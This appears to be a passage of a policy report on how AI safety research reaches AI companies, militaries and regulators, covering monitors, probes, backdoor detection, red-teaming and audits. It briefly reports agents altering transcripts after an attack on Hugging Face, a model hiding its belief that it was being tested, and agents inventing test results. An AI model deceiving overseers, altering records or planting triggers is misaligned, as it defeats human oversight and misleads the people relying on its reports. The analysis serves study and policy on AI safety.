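Anthropic has used a misuse-detection method called self-assessment since June 2026. After each reply, the system gives the model a short instruction to judge whether the conversation was safe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these judgments with those of a stronger, separate classifier. Self-assessment caught 78 percent of the conversations that the classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of the most serious ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

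Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. For a 10,000-token conversation, a separate monitor would have to process all 10,000 tokens, whereas self-assessment might add 100.

Zhang and colleagues say the technique builds on earlier work in which models monitor themselves. They cite four examples, including a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded largely by donors. The post is about monitors that reuse a model's stored working in much the same way. Anthropic was using its version at most eighteen months later. The company's acknowledgement of the earlier work is better evidence of influence than the timing of the filtering papers. But Anthropic might have developed self-assessment without Greenblatt, and one of the other papers may have mattered more.

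Other monitors depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An early tool was the probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal described probes in 2016. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, thanks colleagues for adding probes to the versions of Gemini that customers use. Many researchers had improved the technique in between, so Google did not get it from any single laboratory.

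*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes a piece of the activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training improves the reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, having already used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release. The check revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

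*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Everyone who developed this method worked at Anthropic, so it is an example of fast adoption but not of a company taking up outside research.

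Interpretability also shows how a company's demand for safety research can grow. As with the Predator drone, most of the demand came after the technology. Lindsey's team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks, a long-term effort. It now favours work that could help within six to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss whatever the model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

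This demand also has a commercial reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. A tool that made models easier to understand could open those markets.

### What keeps outside research out

An outside group often cannot test its method on the model that most needs it. After the attack on Hugging Face, staff from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's report, which Henry quotes, they had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written but could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A tool that read the model's internal activity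 might have provided a useful check, but the investigators could not have tried one.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators more access. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed people from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, and will let them see much of what its internal risk teams see. A university group that wanted to try a new training method on Claude would need a different arrangement.

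Researchers without access usually work on smaller models, and the results may not carry over. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while Kimi K3 had nearly 3 trillion. A much larger model might work out the biology filtered out of its training data from general science. EleutherAI and another nonprofit wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes as models grow, but lacked the computing power. O'Brien's team also tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and did not train the models to hold conversations.

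Companies face this problem with their own research too. Anthropic has developed a method called GRAM, which could help it control who can use a model's potentially dangerous abilities. It has not tested GRAM on a model of the size it sells or applied it to any version of Claude. The experiments measured how well a model predicted the next piece of text rather than how well it did real tasks. In DARPA's terms, GRAM is a component that works in the laboratory, and Anthropic has not yet put it into use even though it is both the developer and the customer.

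A method that works can still be too expensive to run. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the whole run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. At $3 per processor-hour, that is less than $9,000. A frontier company has much more text to filter, but it pays only once per training run. A monitor costs money with every conversation, and an error rate that looks small in a paper may be expensive in practice. If a company handles 100 million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces a million false alarms a day. Self-assessment partly deals with this by giving each flagged conversation a priority for human review.

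An outside team may not know about these constraints because companies reveal so little. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI and had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that the companies "don't really tell you anything" about how they prepare training data. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. Outsiders may therefore spend a year on a problem that a company has already solved, or solve a version of it that the company does not have. Anita Jones had the same worry about civilian ARPAs.

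Finally, companies with large research teams may prefer to do the work themselves. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could match or exceed all these outsiders combined, at least for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, nearly three months early. This is probably good for security, since an automated system can keep testing day and night. The company also depends less on hundreds of outside testers, who might have found problems that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

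### How often do companies use outside work?

Nobody has estimated a transition rate for AI safety research like the one the Potomac Institute estimated for DARPA's 1991 programs. To do so, somebody would have to choose a group of outside projects before knowing their results, then ask the AI companies which ones they had used. The companies might refuse to answer, and some engineers would not remember where they first saw an idea.

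*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of about five years of studies, is the closest thing to a survey. It found both progress and persistent difficulties in responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness and ethics as well as safety. The studies it reviews look at particular jobs, organisations and interventions, so they help explain how the work gets done but do not provide an adoption rate.

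Citations give rougher evidence of whether companies use outside research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI published between 2020 and March 2025. In safety and reliability, papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than those from leading universities. Companies and universities wrote surprisingly few papers together, and the amount of published research appeared to fall between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind.

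These figures suggest that companies lead the field, but they do not show that companies ignore everyone else. People cite company papers partly because companies have the most interesting models. An engineer can also use a university's idea without writing a paper about it. In its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon says it funds academic work on AI risks and uses findings that other institutions present at conferences. The quoted passage does not name any finding that Amazon has put into a product.

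### Reasons to expect a short handover

AI companies still have some advantages over the armed services as customers for research. They employ many safety researchers, who can read a paper and try its method on a company model within a week. The companies don't need Congress to approve a new budget line. A software monitor needs no factory, and the company can switch it off if it causes trouble. Anthropic's monitor came eighteen months or less after Greenblatt's post, which would be very fast for a new helicopter part.

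The companies also need reliable agents. If an agent deletes a customer's files or invents test results, the customer may switch to a competitor. Research that prevents such failures improves the product, even if the researchers were thinking about more serious dangers. As agents take on longer and more important tasks, the AI companies will probably want more of this research.

People can also carry ideas into a company. Military officers on assignment at DARPA play a similar role. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. Fellowships are a smaller route. A project from Anthropic's fellowship program, described in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of the company's interpretability tools, partly by including a technique posted on the forum LessWrong. The result is a research tool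 rather than a production monitor.

This is a good argument that companies will quickly adopt methods that are cheap, easy to test and useful to paying customers. It is weaker for research on dangers that customers never see. A company will hear about it quickly if an agent deletes a customer's files, but the customer may never find out that a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's cybersecurity test and had no say in whether the monitor was running.

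## Could governments be the buyers of AI safety research?

Governments have two reasons to pay for safety research that AI companies may neglect. They answer to the people a disaster would harm, and they run their own AI systems, some in weapons. Defence and intelligence agencies were funding this kind of research years before ChatGPT.

### Research on tricked and sabotaged models

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. Someone who knows how an image-recognition system works can design a sticker that makes it mistake a tank for a school bus. Earlier defences usually worked against one kind of attack and failed against others. GARD's teams developed new defences, some of them with researchers at Google. They also built Armory, a testbed that lets researchers try a defence against a range of known attacks and get repeatable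 results, according to DARPA (2021).

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which helps the rest of the department adopt AI. DARPA also released tools to the public. It requested $10 million for the program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because GARD was ending.

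This counts as a transition under the Pentagon's 2022 definition but not under the stricter one in Richardson's study. A DARPA official said the tools could be customised for military use, so someone still had to do that work and persuade the people running each system to accept it.

IARPA's TrojAI program, which started in 2020, looked for trojans, which are faults that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. A model with a trojan might identify soldiers correctly until one of them wears a particular patch, and then classify him as a civilian. A saboteur can plant a trojan by altering the training data or the finished model. An agency that gets its models from someone else may be unable to check how they were made.

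The research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main detection methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, which is fast but works less well on large models. The other searches for the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

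In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from sabotaged ones whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers then tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who gets many chances does not need a trigger that works every time. But 12 models is a small sample, and less reliable triggers made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models.

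Nobody in the TrojAI program found a dependable way to remove a trojan without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues also consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. The program began when the main worry was image recognition, and the technology changed faster than a six-year program could adapt.

So far, TrojAI's clearest users are other researchers, though intelligence agencies may be using its detectors without saying so. TrojAI's teams produced more than 150 publications, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the program's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI. He also wanted an organisation to test models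 before the government buys them, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods. According to the final report, other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work.

DARPA's current SABER program has likely customers from the start. It is building a "red team" to attack battlefield AI systems and find their weaknesses. Most published attacks on AI took place under controlled conditions, so the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. DARPA plans to attack self-driving ground vehicles over nine months of exercises and then do the same with drones. The partners include US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, as SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reported.

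The testing office has to judge these vehicles anyway, so better ways to attack them would help it do its job. SABER's manager is an Army officer on assignment at DARPA, which is the kind of link Anita Jones thought civilian agencies lacked. It is too early to say whether this will be enough. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026, so the work will probably continue into 2028.

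### What became of the AI Action Plan's proposal

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) and AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set). DARPA runs the resulting program, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 the organisers brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) set out 15 of them that June.

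One challenge is to work out why an agent failed after a long series of actions when nobody can see inside the model. Another is to build models that recognise when a task is beyond their ability and stop to ask a person for help. Universities propose projects, and a council selects teams to present in person and then chooses the winners. Matthew Marge, the program manager, expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more and last up to a year (Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). In the first round, each project was limited to $1.5 million. Teams get access to advanced models and cloud computing, which outside researchers often lack, and should normally release their results under open-source licences.

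AI Forge has attracted many researchers but was slow to start research. In August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's research forum website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November the organisers had prepared a second set of nine challenges, including how to control AI systems that do research by themselves, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

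DARPA justifies the program by arguing that private companies neglect the unusual needs of military AI, such as working with old equipment and meeting strict certification rules, because meeting them offers no immediate commercial payoff. That is probably true of old military equipment but less true of interpretability and control. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its interpretability research, and any company that sells agents wants them to stay within bounds.

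The Pentagon does not train the leading AI models, so it can't apply most of this research by itself. DARPA hopes to reduce the technical risk enough for AI companies to invest in the same directions. The Pentagon would then buy the improved models, so the companies would again be the first customers for the research.

Some of the research, such as a tool for investigating an AI agent's mistakes, could go straight to the military. The Army, Navy and Air Force are among AI Forge's sponsors, so they will hear about the tool early. But suppose a university team starts in January 2027 and demonstrates its tool that December. The Army could ask for money in its next spending proposals, in early 2028, and receive it in October 2029. By then the team's award would have been over for almost two years, and the tool might not work on the models in use.

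### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Suppose a drone should obey only its own operator. Even if it rejects a million forged commands in testing, the next might get through. A proof covers every possible command, provided the specification is right and the hardware works as the engineers assumed.

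DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) in 2011 to apply such methods to vehicles. *DARPA's HACMS Program* explains that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then used them on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS and wrote that paper, now runs ARIA.

At first, a red team could break into the helicopter's flight computer and take control of the whole aircraft. Engineers rebuilt the software using formal methods and gave the same team six weeks to try again, but the team failed. The engineers then gave the team access to a non-essential part of the system, and it could not get any further. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that the safety pilots did not notice the attack. Hackers at a large security conference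 later failed to break into the quadcopter.

DARPA had a convincing demonstration and a customer in its own department. Yet in June 2025, fourteen years after HACMS began, it was still trying to create what Fisher called "a customer base" for these methods (Breaking Defense, *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack*, 2025). Shull's *Provable Security* (2026) counts more than 20 successful transitions to Pentagon purchasing programs, but Mills and colleagues, who work with DARPA's director, describe the successes as small-scale and "largely unharnessed by the services". Both descriptions may be fair, since 20 transitions are few for a department with more than 80 programs on just one of its routes for buying software.

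Forrest Shull, the Pentagon official responsible for advanced software, gives several reasons. Few people in government or industry have the necessary skills, and the tools are hard to fit into the way programmers normally work. Many managers assume that proofs cost too much and take too long. The Pentagon also lacks clear rules that reward contractors for using them.

The last problem alone can keep a good method from being used. Suppose one company offers to write a drone's software for $50 million and another offers to write it with proofs for $55 million. If the Air Force's scoring gives no credit for the proofs, the second company will probably lose. It will then leave the proofs out of its next bid, even if they would have saved the Air Force far more than $5 million in repairs and updates.

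Buyers also find it hard to value protection against an attack that hasn't happened. Fisher complained that people take the absence of a catastrophic hack as evidence that none is coming. She pointed out that an enemy preparing for war would have no reason to give a warning by attacking early. AI companies have the same difficulty valuing protection against rare disasters, so a military customer does not solve it.

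In its report on the 2026 defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting DARPA's formal methods into use. One proposal under discussion would let a program start with simple requirements and add stricter ones later. The table lists what a contractor would have to deliver at each level of strictness.

| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
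| 1 | An automatically generated description of how the system fits together |
| 2 | Descriptions of every valid input at every point where data enters |
| 3 | A certificate that the software handles memory safely, which rules out a common kind of flaw |
| 4 | Proofs that the system has particular properties |
| 5 | A full specification, with proofs of security against defined threats |

This would help a purchasing officer who can't judge a proof but can check that a certificate has arrived. In May 2026, Shull was still asking how the government should describe such requirements in a contract and how it would know whether the work had succeeded.

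DARPA is also paying for part of the adoption. It shares the cost of projects of about two years with each of the services, to measure how much time, money and expertise the methods require. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone partly because it had lower technical and cultural barriers. That is a sensible place to start, but the results may make adoption look easier than it would be on other aircraft.

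### Software that nobody buys centrally

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, had no natural customer for much of its work. Competitors built AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on such software, but volunteers maintain a lot of it, and no purchasing department is responsible for its security.

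The organisers planted flaws in real programs for the final. The seven competing systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average task cost about $152, much less than a human expert would charge for several hours of work. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the first prize of $4 million.

DARPA and ARPA-H had the finalists release their systems as open-source software. They also offered another $1.4 million in prizes for getting the tools used in software that matters to critical infrastructure. This was an unusual and sensible use of prize money, since research competitions normally end when someone wins. But the $1.4 million was only about 5 percent of the $29.5 million in main prizes, or $200,000 per finalist if split equally.

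That money could pay an engineer to work with a few open-source projects for a year, but not for permanent maintenance of thousands. The volunteers also have to check each proposed repair, because an automatic fix can break something else. A tool that finds flaws very cheaply may therefore give them more work than they can handle, unless someone also pays for their time.

### Does the military want the same safety as the public?

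Military funding for AI safety research could also help civilians, as military funding for early computing did. Soldiers and hospital patients both benefit when an AI system does what its operator intended, indicates when its output is uncertain and resists sabotage. A tool that detects a trojan in a drone's software might also detect one in a bank's.

The military's interests differ from the public's over how much risk is worth taking. One of AI Forge's challenges is to protect systems that keep learning while in use. DARPA starts from the view that the military benefits of such systems outweigh their risks. That may be true for an army whose enemy changes tactics every week, but a hospital might prefer a system that does not change after testing. DARPA also wants controls that do not make a system less effective on its mission, whereas the public may sometimes prefer a safer but less effective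 system.

Another difference is whom the system should obey. DARPA defines AI control as making systems "reliably execute human intent", which in practice means the intent of a military operator. This research helps stop a drone from attacking the wrong building, but it doesn't stop an operator from ordering a harmful attack, and it may make the drone better at carrying out the order. The supplier could forbid certain uses, but that would restrict its own customer, and the Pentagon objected strongly when Anthropic did this.

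### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

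The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for illegal surveillance or of removing people from decisions about weapons. It argued that Congress and the elected government, rather than a private supplier, should decide what the military may do. It also argued that commanders cannot negotiate with a company during a crisis, and that a supplier able to alter or withdraw a model might do so during an operation.

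Anthropic replied that its models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers as well as civilians. It argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic also claimed that the government was punishing it for expressing these views.

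The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the case went to two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

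Safety research could weaken the case for Anthropic's limit on weapons, which is partly about reliability, but not for its limit on surveillance. Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. A more reliable model would be better at surveillance, so that limit would matter just as much even if the model were perfect. The Pentagon could therefore fund every project in AI Forge without resolving the disagreement over surveillance.

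The appeals court's reasoning also affects which safety methods a military buyer would want. AI companies often detect misuse by monitoring conversations and cutting off the people responsible. The public may welcome this, but the Pentagon could see it as outside interference with its equipment. It would probably prefer a model that its own staff monitor and that the supplier can't change without permission. Research on detecting sabotage therefore suits that customer better than research on helping suppliers control how people use their models.

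The Pentagon was a fairly small customer for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, it would have accounted for less than 2 percent of that. Chip makers had begun to neglect military needs when the government still bought 12 percent of their output. But the Pentagon had more power than its spending alone gave it, because a government can also threaten a company's other business. The designation put pressure on Pentagon contractors not to use Claude in their military work.

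### Safeguarded AI and the UK AI Security Institute

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program tries to apply formal verification to systems that use AI. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to balance its grid. Engineers describe the grid mathematically and specify what must never happen, such as a dangerous voltage. The AI then proposes a way of running the grid, with a proof that it stays within those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof, so the company does not have to trust the AI. If conditions no longer match the description, an older and more cautious system takes over.

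The intended users were mainly organisations that run such complicated systems, rather than the companies that build general-purpose chatbots. This choice is reasonable because a grid operator already knows its safety limits and can express them in numbers. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact specification for a chatbot that must never mislead its users. The approach also depends on an accurate description of the grid, because a correct proof based on a wrong description could still lead to a blackout.

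ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine-learning part. It dropped this plan in late 2025, when commercial models were quickly improving at mathematics and programming, and concentrated more on tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. An agency that could not redirect the money might have spent years building something that companies were about to sell. The change also made ARIA more dependent on finding people who want proofs. Fisher knows from HACMS that finding them can be hard, even with a military customer and a helicopter that hackers could not take over.

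The UK AI Security Institute is closer to being a customer for research on advanced models. The institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. It therefore needs better ways to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or notices that it is being tested. Its own researchers can try new methods straight away. In 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, so that other governments, companies and universities could use it.

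The institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Contributors to the fund include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Like ARPA-E's cost-sharing partners, they have not promised to use the results.

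The institute can identify problems and test solutions, but it does not operate an AI service for millions of people. If one of the 60 projects produces a better training method, an AI company must still adopt it and pay to run it. The institute sees the companies' models through voluntary agreements, so it can recommend a method but cannot order them to use it. It has an advantage over a university because the companies already take part in its tests, and an unfavourable result may embarrass them.

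### What civilian agencies ask for when they buy AI

Tax offices, benefits agencies and public hospitals could create demand for safety research through their contracts. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies have to test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards and stop using any that do not meet the requirements. A companion memo told them to include contract terms that let them do this. The rules exclude national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

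These terms create some demand for better tests and monitors. An agency that must check a benefits system for errors every month will want a cheap way to do it, and a supplier that provides one may win the contract. The rules are less useful for research on rare disasters, because they mostly concern harm to the people an agency serves. An official buying software to sort benefit claims has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

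The European Commission has supported a set of model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025. They cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and a town council could copy them without hiring an AI expert. But using them is voluntary, and they would put most of the pressure on the company that sells the council the finished system. That seller may have licensed its model from an AI company and have no say in how that company trains it.

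Government contracts can also reduce a supplier's control over how its models are used. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the US government, proposed a clause that would require AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use. The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic. Under the proposal, suppliers could still make their models more reliable, but they could not forbid lawful uses they consider dangerous.

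Civilian agencies could use their spending to push for better safeguards, but at first they were spending very little. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. If an agency had refused to renew over a missing safeguard, its supplier would have lost at most $1 in current sales. The companies presumably hoped for larger contracts later and wanted government employees to get used to their products.

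## Can rules, audits and insurance create demand for AI safety research?

A government can create demand for safety research without buying anything. If a law requires an AI company to show that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the company needs a suitable test and may pay a research group for one. An outside auditor who has to check the result also needs tests, and so does an insurer deciding how much to charge the company.

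Such a law changes what a safeguard is worth. In the earlier example, protection against a rare disaster cost a company $20 million a year and saved it only $1 million. If the company needed that protection to sell a model worth $2 billion a year, $20 million would be cheap. But the company would still look for the cheapest way to satisfy the law, so a vague law may produce more paperwork than research.

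### From a virology exam to a legal duty

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test with several partners in April 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in a virus laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions they were given in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

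OpenAI was already using a set of SecureBio's virology questions when the paper came out. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, listed the test in its public policy on managing risk. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow such a policy. A company that names the virology test in its policy and then skips it now risks a fine, so the law helps preserve demand that already existed.

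The test measures knowledge, and a model that outscores most virologists might still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. A company whose model scores high therefore needs further evidence. It might pay for a trial of whether the model improves beginners' laboratory work, or pay outsiders to attack the model's safeguards.

### What the law requires

The table separates binding law from voluntary promises as of early December 2026.

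| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Not always required | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Optional way to comply with the Act | Required, with exceptions | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 1, 2026 | Companies must disclose it but need not arrange it | $1 million per violation |
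| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies promise to hire an auditor | None |

The EU's rules are the most demanding. They place extra duties on companies that release the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, normally those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, these companies have had to test the models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

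The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected evaluators to be scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

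Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but they can comply by reporting that none did. In 2024, the state's legislature passed a stricter bill that required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

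New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The federal government has passed no comparable law. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 to clear up confusion over its approach to frontier models, but was not making its rules public. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to share its framework while Congress considered legislation. Secrecy also weakens any demand for research, because a university group can't design a test for a rule without reading it.

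### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the accord of September 29, 2026, which calls for four layers of checks. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team makes sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

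The companies agreed that by December 31 each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls include monitoring to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their board committee meetings by then.

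The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. With so little time, they will probably use tests that already exist. Demand for new tests may come later, if the first audits reveal something that nobody knows how to check.

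Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they made in 2023. The average score was about half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they revealed. An outside auditor could help with that problem if somebody publishes the findings.

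### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this can be. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80 percent less likely than auditors hired by plants to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

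AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, but the accord has no such provision. Checking the auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. Two capable teams may get different results from the same AI model if one tries harder to bring out a dangerous ability.

Even an honest auditor may have little power. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to comparing bank supervisors with outside evaluators such as METR. Bank supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish an embarrassing report, but it can't stop a company from training its next model. The accord's auditors will be in much the same position, although their reports will go to independent directors as well as managers.

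Audits may also bring in little money for research. Suppose six companies each pay their auditors $10 million a year, and the auditors spend a tenth of it developing better tests. The total would be $6 million a year, enough for four projects at the per-project funding limit in AI Forge's first round. An auditor also has little reason to publish a good test, since competitors could use it for free. Audits are therefore more likely to put existing research to use than to fund new research.

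### Liability and the California suit

Courts can also make companies pay for neglecting safety. In 1928 two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be liable for failing to use a published safety method, even if its competitors don't use it either.

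California's suit against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, filed on November 16, 2026, makes a related argument on different legal grounds, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The tugboat owners could similarly have argued that other owners lacked radios too.

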